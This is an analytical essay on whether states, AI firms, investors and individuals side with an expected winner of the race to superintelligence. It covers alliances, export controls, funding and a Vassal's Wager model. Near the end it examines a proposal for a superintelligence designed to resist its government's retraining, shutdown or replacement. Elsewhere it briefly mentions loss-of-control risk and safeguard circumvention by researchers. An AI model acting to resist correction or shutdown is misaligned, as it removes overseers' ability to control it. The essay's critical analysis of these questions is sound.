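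The Emirates' spending in America is suggestive evidence of bandwagoning. The country matches its data centres at home with equally large ones in America, which an ordinary customer would not normally have to do for a supplier. But these data centres are also investments that should earn a return, and the Emirates has a great deal of oil money to invest. The evidence would be stronger if the Emirates stood to lose money on them.

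### Did anyone see a winner coming?

Leicht explains the missing first mark by arguing that most governments had not thought hard enough about AI to bet on it. When the Biden administration proposed its three tiers, it placed India in the second, which threatened any plan to build large data centres, and it split the European Union's members between tiers. Leicht found no meaningful public reaction from the countries affected, though a government that expected AI to decide the distribution of world power would surely have complained.

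Leicht was writing while Washington was still working out a replacement for the tiers, so his argument needs some updating. Dozens of governments have since signed American declarations on AI. This suggests that they now pay more attention to AI, but it doesn't show that they foresee superintelligence. Leicht warned against taking announcements as proof of awareness, and thought middle powers would have to show it by accepting hard trade-offs in foreign policy. By that standard, the Emirates and South Korea have done more than most members of Pax Silica.

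Leicht's argument implies that the United States will find it hard to recruit governments that underrate AI, because they won't make large or lasting concessions for something they barely value. He compares the task to selling Nvidia shares in 2015, when there were buyers but few would pay a price that reflected the company's future growth. If he is right, better forecasts of AI progress would lead more governments to side with Washington. They might also lead to more resistance, since he expects some countries that miss out on AI to try to slow it down, perhaps by cutting off equipment or attacking data centres.

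Governments that side with the expected winner also have trouble knowing what winning would mean. AI Frontiers notes that neither superpower has settled on a clear condition for victory, because officials within each disagree about it. The Emirates can negotiate over a number of chips, but they would have difficulty judging what a share in victory is worth when the expected winner has not defined victory.

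Tran offers a different explanation, which is that countries benefit from staying uncommitted. Nobody knows whose technology or rules will prevail, so a country that chooses early could end up with incompatible systems and an angry former partner. While it delays, each superpower has a reason to treat it well. If Washington presses South Korea too hard, it may push the country towards China, and Chinese pressure may make South Korea comply more fully with American controls.

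Hedging works only while the race remains open, so a government that hedges is implicitly forecasting that it will stay open, whether or not it means to. Tran does not claim that the three governments planned these strategies or even thought of themselves as pursuing them. Bandwagoning can also be unplanned, since a country can become closely aligned with the United States through a series of separate purchases.

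### The cost of keeping a choice

Middle powers that followed Leicht and Ball's advice to concentrate on adopting AI would be demanding customers. They would need contracts and technical arrangements that guarantee their access to imported models. They would also have to replace the tax revenue they lost as income moved from workers to owners and from their own economies to the countries that build AI. To do so, they might look for a bottleneck, a part of the AI economy that others can't do without.

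Ball has advised the White House on AI, and the plan would suit American exporters. It would also suit Chinese exporters if their models were cheaper or more reliable.

The reliability of access to American models became a concern in June 2026. According to Brookings, an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the company could not check users' nationality in real time, it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Citizens of countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration six months earlier also lost access.

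Brookings concludes that middle powers need enough AI capacity of their own to keep a choice between America and China. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool their strengths in industrial AI, such as the systems that run hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who controls the supplier. It doesn't propose that they build rivals to the best American models. China would be a formidable competitor even in industrial AI, having installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

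Brookings acknowledges that the plan would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Japan's new Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is building models for robots and factories, is planned to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so a project meant to give Japan more independence would still leave it exposed to American export rules.

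Schweller expected joining to be common because it is easier than resisting, and the same seems true of keeping a choice open. Brookings observes that Japan and South Korea joined Pax Silica despite growing doubts about American trustworthiness, because middle powers had built no framework of their own. France at first opposed the European Union's membership, but the European Commission signed in June 2026. These governments joined the strongest group available, but there is little sign that they expected it to win outright. They seem closer to Walt's weak states without credible allies than to Schweller's jackals.

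The record up to late 2026 shows a lot of hedging and purchasing and some balancing against China. Only the Emirates' behaviour might count as bandwagoning, and only if its rulers expect a decisive American victory. The most alarming forecasts of superintelligence date from November 2026, after almost all of these agreements were made. If governments come to believe these forecasts, what they ask for could change quickly.

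Washington may also force governments to choose sides. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement on AI. According to Brookings's summary, the draft says that signing the Pax Silica declaration is a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is evidently China's cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover the kind of independent project that Brookings recommends. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

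If it did, countries would have more to lose by hedging, much as holdouts faced a penalty in the worked example. Kazakhstan would have to leave one of its two groups or stay in both and find out whether Washington was serious. Countries that gave up Chinese ties only after receiving more chips would still look as if they had done it for the chips. If some gave them up only for a place in the American group, their choice would be much harder to explain unless they expected America to win.

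## Do AI companies, investors and individuals act like bandwagoners?

Washington can't offer anyone a share in superintelligence without the companies that would build it. Those companies are possible patrons, because they need support, including money, staff and friendly laws, and some of their leaders have publicly described what supporters might get in return. Their investors and employees are possible joiners, but they could act the same way as bandwagoners simply because they want a good salary or a rising share price.

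### What the would-be patrons offer

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technology was in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own.

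Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to hold this lead, but he says little about what allies would gain by helping. He spells out a bargain for the losers instead, which America would offer China and other adversaries once it was clear that America would win. America would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them. In return, they would accept limits on the technology's spread. He hopes the offer would dissuade them from a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

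This gives other countries little reason to join early. As in the worked example, generous terms for latecomers make waiting attractive, and Aschenbrenner would offer a settlement even to countries that had raced against America to the end. By May 2026, most of his technical forecasts were holding up, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, but no coordinated coalition of democracies had formed. Pax Silica hardly counts as one, since its members include Gulf monarchies, and Aschenbrenner had warned against building data centres "in dictatorships that offer easy money".

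Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appealed to joiners more directly in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy" (quoted in Corr 2025, *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As support grew, the coalition's worst adversaries would become so isolated that they too would do better to give up competing. Democracies might then keep the upper hand in an "eternal 1991", a phrase from the essay quoted in Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need*.

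Amodei was proposing to create a bandwagon deliberately, with a reward for joining and a growing penalty for staying out. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, makes the penalty more explicit. He wants it to become steadily more attractive to join the coalition and "less and less attractive to be outside it". Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries and use AI to defend each other. Countries that are not natural allies could join later if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. He thinks a country only three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

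A country might still join the coalition for reasons unrelated to who wins. Members would coordinate their safety rules, and Amodei wants governments to have the power to block the release of dangerous models, which could slow development. It is also unclear how complete a victory he has in mind. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that advocates of racing usually avoid the term "decisive strategic advantage", and that Amodei wrote in 2024 of "robust military superiority", which might leave China's nuclear deterrent intact. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the plan is against America's own security interests because nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition could win the race and then lose control of what it had built.

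A company also has trouble delivering on such an offer. The export-control order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models came one day after Amodei published his 2026 essay, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). A company that needs money can't be very selective about its supporters either. In July 2025 Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the message with his earlier argument that democracies should decide how powerful AI enters the world. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's next funding round that September and received shares without having to promote democracy.

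In May 2025 OpenAI turned a similar offer into a product, OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with building data centres at home, a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and funding for start-ups. In exchange, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, and so in what the company called continued American-led AI leadership. The United Arab Emirates became the first partner that month, and its investment company MGX helped finance Stargate, as ORF Middle East notes. OpenAI announced projects in Norway and Britain later that year.

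Partners must pay into Stargate as a condition of the deal, which speeds up American AI. But they get their own data centre whether or not OpenAI comes out ahead, so the programme looks more like a sale with an unusual form of payment than like bandwagoning. OpenAI's language has also varied. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in March 2025 that "whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world", according to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025). In February 2026 George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's country programme, warned a summit in New Delhi that nations without AI could end up weaker and poorer. A government that accepted his warning could still buy AI from anyone. By May, with Trump at a summit in China, Lehane was telling reporters that AI "transcends" ordinary trade disputes, and Axios' *The 3 big conflicts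 in AI race against China* (2026) described AI leaders as recognising a need for global cooperation.

### How companies sell the race at home

In Washington, AI companies ask for support mainly by warning about China. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim study this campaign in *When the chips are down* (April 2026) and describe technology firms and investors as "power brokers" in the race. Liu made much of the same argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

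Technology executives were warning American officials about Chinese competition in AI before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He made a similar case in August 2026, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a line that Rendall and colleagues quote. The data company Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling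 Trump that America must win the AI war.

Companies and investors also use the warnings to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a 2024 bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its 2025 submission on the government's AI plan and brought it into every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules. These arguments assume that a country must give up safety oversight to win, a belief that Abiri (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He thinks the belief is wrong because AI capabilities spread too quickly for deregulation to give any country a lasting lead.

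Liu accepts that some people making these arguments are sincere. But companies have used the same goal to justify opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that America can win, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. At least one of them must be wrong about how to win, and each recommends the policy that suits its business or its long-held views. According to a disclosure in Liu's article, the publisher's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls.

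An official who believes these warnings and helps American companies is balancing against China. The companies get the money and light regulation that a patron might want from bandwagoners, but they get them by making China look dangerous. Only the Trump administration's version of the story, in which the whole world runs on American technology, gives other countries a winner to join. Liu also doubts that China is in the same race. China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, although the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI.

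### What investors fear missing

According to ORF Middle East's figures, the largest cloud companies may more than double their annual spending between 2024 and 2026. Their chief executives often justify the spending by pointing to what they would lose if they missed out, but they don't all have the same loss in mind.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, comes close to betting on a decisive winner. In June 2025 he told shareholders that he was going all in on OpenAI and wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform for artificial superintelligence within ten years. He compared that position to those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies dominate markets but do not govern, so even Son seems to expect a very large business rather than a new world order.

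Aschenbrenner went into investing soon after publishing his essay. He became famous for what traders called the "Leopold trade", which *The New Yorker*, quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Prajan, 2026), described as buying shares in companies that supply data centres and betting against vulnerable software firms. Suppliers make money whichever laboratory is ahead, so the trade required a belief in AI but not in any particular winner. He later made a more specific bet. In a letter to his investors in November 2026, he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and backed Anthropic, while expecting Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026).

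Aschenbrenner's record also suggests that believing in superintelligence is not enough to keep a supporter's money invested. His fund reached $45 billion in July 2026, reportedly with heavy borrowing. Chip shares then fell, and lenders' demands forced the fund to sell its leveraged stocks at a discount, although Aschenbrenner had not changed his mind about AI. Its assets fell to about $10 billion, according to Hugh Son (2026) in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund*. By early August it was investing again, with a $400 million bet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*. The fund had gained 439 per cent in 2026 before the crash, so a 65 per cent loss in the third quarter still left it at almost 1.9 times its value at the start of the year (5.39 × 0.35).

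Most of the big companies explain their AI spending in terms closer to ordinary profit-seeking than to bandwagoning. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that Google could find other uses for any data centres it didn't need for AI. Amazon's Andy Jassy told analysts in February 2025 that the company buys equipment only when it sees strong signs of demand. The same month, Microsoft's Satya Nadella argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that business customers want more than one supplier and that open-source models would help stop any one company from taking the whole market.

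Zuckerberg is harder to classify. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran a bigger risk if it built too slowly and superintelligence came early. He expects a decisive moment, as a bandwagoner would, but Meta was trying to win the race to superintelligence itself rather than join an expected winner.

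Lenders have even less reason to care who wins, because they collect the same interest whether a borrower wins the AI race or just stays solvent. The Irish Times (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that companies would borrow $570 billion in 2026 to build AI infrastructure. This debt shows that lenders expect to be repaid, but it is little evidence of what they expect from superintelligence.

Investors rarely admit to copying one another, but they sometimes notice others doing it. Bryan Yeo, the chief investment officer of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, said in October 2025 that any start-up with an AI label could get a very high valuation. Aschenbrenner's admirers searched his fund's quarterly filings for shares to buy. Investors who copy others can put a lot of money into AI without any opinion about who will control it.

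### How much to believe

All these speakers gain from sounding like winners. A developer that looks likely to win attracts money and staff, and may discourage its rivals. A chief executive who has just announced record spending has to reassure shareholders. They would probably say the same things even if they didn't believe them. Aschenbrenner also has personal ties to the company he backs. His wife is chief of staff to Amodei, according to Prajan.

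Speeches show what the speakers think will persuade their audience. If companies keep telling governments that the winner will build the world's AI infrastructure, they presumably think that some governments want to be on the winner's side. Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI when Nadella played down the idea of a single winner, and Amodei wrote about enriching dictators in a message meant only for his staff.

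Investors' funding decisions are even better evidence. In October 2024 OpenAI reportedly asked investors not to fund a list of its rivals, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Some major backers did so anyway. MGX invested in OpenAI that month and later in both xAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's most important early backer, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Investors who own shares in several rivals are hedging, and they expect at least one of those companies to do very well.

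### Shares without votes

Anthropic's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, seems at first to be a good test of whether investors are bandwagoning. *Fortune* reported that month that most of the board is elected by a trust whose trustees cannot directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders would supply money and get almost no control. Walt described bandwagoning as an unequal exchange of this kind, in which the weaker party makes concessions and accepts a subordinate role.

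But technology companies have offered similar terms for years. The messaging company Snap sold shares with no votes in 2017, and Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes with a much smaller share of its equity. Snap's investors accepted those terms without expecting the company to become a superpower whose favour they would need. Anthropic asks for somewhat more than Snap did, since it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh its social mission against shareholders' returns. Investors might accept that because they trust the founders, or because they expect so much profit that votes seem unimportant.

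Shares are also a poor record of loyalty. Early and late buyers receive the same dividend, and early buyers' only advantage is a lower price. Shareholders can sell the next day, and once shares are trading, most purchases send no money to the company. Stronger evidence of bandwagoning would be a contract that promised early backers something other than money, such as priority access to a superintelligence or a say in how it behaved.

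Before its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI warned investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Investors who took this seriously should have asked for a reward other than money. But the known terms were about money, including a cap on the earliest backers' profits of 100 times their original stake. These backers seem to have expected that such a return would still be worth having.

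### Working for the winner

Staff contribute more directly to the speed of AI than most shareholders do, and some of them reason a little like bandwagoners. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. An employee who accepts this joins a likely winner to gain some influence over what it builds. *Diplomacy during AI takeoff* predicted that countries would want the same from their alliances. But an employee can want this influence without hoping for personal favours afterwards, and some would leave if they lost it.

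A researcher who joins the expected winner also gets a large salary, interesting problems and clever colleagues. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Several researchers moved to Meta that summer, although few people then thought it was leading the race. They may have moved for the money, or because they expected Meta to catch up. Someone who turned down a much better offer to stay with the expected winner would be a clearer case of bandwagoning, but they might just like their job.

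Fear of joining a "permanent underclass" may also push people into AI. The phrase spread as a half-serious joke in San Francisco in 2025, and Kyle Chayka wrote about it in *The New Yorker*. The fear is that once AI can do every job, people who own little will have no way to earn more, so anyone who wants to be secure has to get rich before then. A programmer who takes this seriously might work very long hours at an AI start-up, which would speed up AI development.

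This fear is about the gap between people who own capital and people who live by working, so it doesn't depend on a single winner. If it is well founded, shares in a broad range of companies might protect someone as well as shares in the leading laboratory. It leads to bandwagoning only among people who think the winner's staff and shareholders will be safe and everyone else will not. Public policy could also weaken the motive. Amodei suggests that governments may need to provide a universal basic income or give everyone an account that holds capital. A programmer who trusted governments to do this would have less reason to hurry.

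### Hoping to please the AI itself

A few people have tried to side with AI itself rather than with a company or country. Anthony Levandowski, a self-driving car engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future, which came to public attention in 2017. Its website suggested that machines might need to see who was friendly to their cause, and said the church planned on "keeping track of who has done what (and for how long)" to help. This closely fits two of the marks of bandwagoning, because it assumes a dominant power and ties good treatment to early support. But the support was negligible. Levandowski said the church never held regular meetings, and he closed it around the end of 2020, though he announced a revival three years later.

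The extreme version of this hope is a threat. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong that became known as Roko's basilisk. Roko argued that a future superintelligence might want to have existed as early as possible, perhaps because it could have saved more lives. It might then punish everyone who had known that it could exist and had not helped to create it, possibly by torturing simulated copies of them. People who foresaw this would start helping now. Roko drew on decision theories popular on the site, in which two parties who can predict each other may strike a bargain without communicating, even if one of them doesn't exist yet.

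Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous. He later said he had never believed the argument and had objected to someone spreading an idea that its author considered dangerous. Most people who have studied the argument think it fails.

The simplest objection is that the AI would already exist by the time it could punish anyone. Punishment would use up resources and couldn't change the past. Roko's reply would be that the AI gains by being the kind of AI that punishes, because people in the past could predict this. Suppose that one person's help is worth *b* to the AI, that punishing a person who refused costs it *c*, and that *q* is the chance that the person refuses despite the threat. Let *d* be how much the AI's really being the punishing kind raises the chance that the person helps. The threat is worthwhile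 for the AI only if

*d* × *b* > *q* × *c*.

Someone living in 2010 couldn't inspect the AI or predict it in any detail. Their decision would depend on what they imagined about the AI and not on what it later turned out to be like, so *d* would be practically zero, and punishing them would waste resources, however few it used. A person who has a policy of ignoring blackmail also reduces *d* to zero. The AI then gains nothing by threatening them, so refusing to take the argument seriously is a fairly good defence against it.

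Roko also considers only one possible AI. Another might resent the people who had rushed to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe, and reward those who had tried to slow its development. Anyone hoping to please a future superintelligence would have to know which kind to expect, and unlike a government choosing between Washington and Beijing, they couldn't judge by a power that already exists.

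## Would the winner reward those who helped it?

A government choosing between Washington and Beijing can't know how its patron will behave after winning, even if it knows whom it is dealing with today. By then the winner may no longer need its helpers, who would depend on its goodwill.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

Political scientists developed the idea of a commitment problem to explain war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates the puzzle with two invented countries. If Strongland has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville, both should prefer dividing whatever they dispute roughly 80 to 20 over going to war.

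This settlement fails if Strongland is about to become much stronger. If its chance of winning will be 99 per cent next year, it will then have every reason to demand a new division, so Weakville may prefer to fight now. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of war to large and rapid shifts in power that undo any promise made before them. An intelligence explosion would be such a shift, and according to the LessWrong post, there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

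A joiner can't be sure that its patron will keep its promises after winning, just as Weakville can't be sure of its enemy's. Suppose that the joiner loses 5 by helping and the patron can give it only 3 in advance. The patron must then give at least 2 after victory, and if it is self-interested, it will do so only if it would lose more than that by breaking its word. While the patron still depends on the joiner's chips, it might lose 10 if the joiner withheld them, so it keeps its word. Once its AI can design and run its own chip factories, the patron may lose almost nothing by angering the joiner. So the joiner would be right to doubt the promise even if the patron made it sincerely. Qin, for example, promised Chu 600 *li* of land but later offered only 6.

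### A small test in June 2026

The export-control order of June 2026 showed foreign users how quickly they could lose access to American AI. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic announced it was extending its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026).

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that led to the order. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Anthropic received the order on 12 June, and it covered even the company's own foreign employees. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

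The order was a response to a security scare, not a judgement on anyone's loyalty. But loyal partners were not exempt, and Anthropic could keep its promise to its partners only as far as the US government allowed. The government also temporarily held back a new OpenAI model. By July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the administration was also deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit.

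Some governments had expected this. ORF Middle East reports that a Singaporean minister told parliament in May not to assume that the country would always get frontier models early.

Pressure from Americans may partly explain why the government reversed its restrictions on foreign users so quickly. Anthropic had shut the models down for everyone, and an American customer sued the government within two weeks. If developers learn to check nationality reliably, a future order could exclude only foreigners and last much longer. The government also had its own reasons to reverse the restrictions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* warned that they were harming American cybersecurity and that the government needed a strategy to keep its allies' support. If the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, it would need that support much less.

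### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) uses the name "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins the race to superintelligence. The paper assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that AI takes over most AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must be the first to build AI that gives it an overwhelming advantage, keep control of that AI, and avoid a war with rivals who see that they are about to lose. Even then, nothing guarantees that the superpower will respect its ally's sovereignty, and the ally would have "absolutely no recourse" if it did not.

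The wager succeeds only if every step in the table goes well, so its overall chance is the product of the chances in each row. These figures are assumed, and each one applies only if the steps above it have gone well.

| What has to happen | Assumed chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The patron gets there first | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| It keeps control of its AI | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| It avoids a ruinous war | 0.85 | 0.408 |
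| It keeps its promise | 0.50 | 0.204 |

The probability that every step holds is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.204, or about one in five, though no single step is especially unlikely. A minister who saw only this result would probably refuse to join, but it doesn't account for what happens to a country that refuses.

### What staying out would avoid

If an American superintelligence escaped human control, it would endanger neutral Switzerland as well as America's partners. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that one state's loss of control threatens the security of all. A nuclear war between superpowers would also do terrible harm to bystanders. These two dangers are reasons not to join the expected winner only to the extent that joining makes them more likely.

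Suppose for the moment that joining changes neither danger, and that both would be just as great if the rival won. Joiners and neutrals then have the same 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68 chance of avoiding disaster, and that figure drops out of the comparison. The joiner is left with a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 chance of a reward. With the payoffs from the earlier worked example (10 for a rewarded joiner, 1 for a joiner whose patron loses or cheats, and 4 for a neutral state), joining is worth

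0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 3.70,

slightly less than the neutral state's 4. If the patron were more than about 56 per cent likely to keep its promise, joining would be the better choice. The wager looked hopeless at one chance in five, but it now depends on a fairly small difference in how far the joiner trusts its patron.

If the joiner's help makes the patron hurry, the chance of keeping control might fall from 0.80 to 0.78 and the chance of avoiding war from 0.85 to 0.84. The trust required for joining to be worthwhile then rises only from 56 to 58 per cent if a disaster is worth 0. If a disaster is worth −100, joining isn't worthwhile even if the patron is certain to keep its promise. A small country can ignore this calculation if its joining wouldn't change these chances, but the Netherlands probably can't, because it has a monopoly on advanced lithography machines.

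Those who join the expected winner may also put themselves at risk. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond to any bid for dominance with sabotage, a dynamic they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If a country hosts its patron's data centres, those data centres would be targets.

A government's chance of a reward also depends on which side it joins. Suppose that a rival superpower has only a 40 per cent chance of winning but is 80 per cent likely to keep its word. A government that joined it would have a 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 chance of a reward, slightly better than the 0.30 from joining the favourite. Nobody can estimate these figures closely enough for that gap to mean much, but a government that looked only at who was ahead would be ignoring how likely each side was to keep its word.

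A country deciding whether to help would also need to know how the winner would treat countries that had not helped. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same group that named the wager, describes the vassal as hoping that the winner will respect its sovereignty, but a neutral country could hope for the same. Joining is worthwhile only if the winner treats helpers better than bystanders. A superpower might instead leave every country alone or subdue them all, and in either case its helpers would be no better off than neutral countries.

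A state that stays neutral can lose out even if nobody punishes it. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can steal their data, impose bad terms of trade or keep its best models for itself. If they don't, they fall behind in productivity, science and military strength. Neutrality could therefore leave a state worse off over time, which would make even a doubtful promise of reward more tempting.

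### Bargaining while the patron still needs help

The bargain of chips for access comes from *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence and thinks the United States might end up producing 99 per cent of the world's output. But it is unclear whether America or China will build it first, so the United States needs help. Davidson wants middle powers to help and, in return, to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

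Much of the plan's first stage is meant to deter AI developers and the US government from cutting middle powers off. Middle powers would host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to AI, and use so much of it that developers would lose a lot of revenue by abandoning them. They could also invest billions or trillions of dollars in AI companies for similar guarantees. They would support American foreign policy but stay able to turn to China if Washington refused them access. Davidson also recommends building factories, robots and batteries, which AI makes more valuable. He wants nuclear-armed middle powers to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack, and he doesn't advise trying to build rival frontier models.

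Davidson thinks AI companies would welcome such terms because a bigger market means more customers and higher prices. Leicht is much less sure, and argues in *Cut Off* that serving another user takes scarce computing power, so a foreign customer may displace an American one. Washington may also give American firms first claim, so a country can't count on money alone to keep it supplied. Falling prices wouldn't solve this, because last year's capabilities get cheaper while the newest model gets more expensive to run.

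Leicht would therefore put a penalty in the contract. A middle power would offer cheap or guaranteed electricity for a data centre, and the developer would promise to always provide its frontier models there. If the developer broke its promise, the host could turn off the power and leave the developer paying for a data centre it couldn't use. If Washington ordered the developer to withhold its models, American technology companies would have a reason to lobby against the order. The United Arab Emirates already has some of what such a deal requires, since Chatham House credits it with using its capital and energy to obtain advanced models.

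This is a sensible way to make a company keep its promises, but the penalty cannot exceed the investment at stake. Losing a $20 billion data centre might worry a chief executive without changing the mind of a government that saw foreign access as a national security threat.

The threat to turn to China is also weak because it works only if Washington believes that a middle power would be better off carrying it out than accepting a refusal, and China's promises suffer from the same commitment problem. One reader who replied to Davidson feared that encouraging countries to play both sides would cause chaos when governments already had enough to manage. Davidson concedes that stronger middle powers could make war more likely and competition more extreme, and that alerting them to superintelligence could bring it sooner.

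### Could allies switch off the winner's data centres?

Davidson's most forceful guarantee is a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, which wants the United States and China to hold similar switches over each other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether a country in that arrangement could detect a violation, could act in time, and would dare to act at all.

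Allies would notice immediately if their models stopped working, but a secret intelligence explosion would be much harder to detect, because America could keep giving them normal access to its models until it no longer needed them. Even if they found out, a delay of a few days could be too long, because America might by then have copied its best model to another site, disabled the shutdown devices in its chips or sent troops to guard the buildings.

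The third and most serious doubt is that a kill switch requires the wronged country to strike first, which is harder to do when it fears retaliation. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, discourages attacks because the victim can strike back. Allies that had already lost access would have less to lose than China would under the AI Futures Project's scheme, where both superpowers would lose their data centres if the switch were pressed. But it is hard to imagine a British prime minister ordering the destruction of American property worth hundreds of billions of dollars over a broken supply agreement.

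### An AI that refuses to crush them

Davidson proposes that if the United States seems on course for total dominance anyway, middle powers should first demand a pause or slowdown. The US might refuse, especially if it thought its AI was safe, so the second step is to demand that developers design superintelligence to refuse to help the US or China crush other countries. At a minimum, the AI would never attack those countries or interfere with their sovereignty. A more generous version would also oblige the US to keep sharing frontier AI.

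In Davidson's optimistic case, this would require Americans to give up only the ability to seize control of other nations, an ability most of them don't want. They could still become as rich as they liked. In return, the other nations would cooperate economically and leave American data centres alone.

The pessimistic case is that America could break the promise in several ways. A later president might order engineers to retrain the AI, turn it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. Congress could pass new laws, and the army could bomb the computers. The promise binds America only if all of these attempts would fail, which would require permanently handing military and political power to AI. Davidson calls this "an insane degree of irrevocable hand-off to AI" and thinks it might be deeply unpopular.

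It would also be extremely hard to verify. Foreign inspectors could perhaps check how developers had trained the system, but they would also have to establish that no combination of people and other AIs could ever overpower it. Davidson compares this to predicting who would win a civil war.

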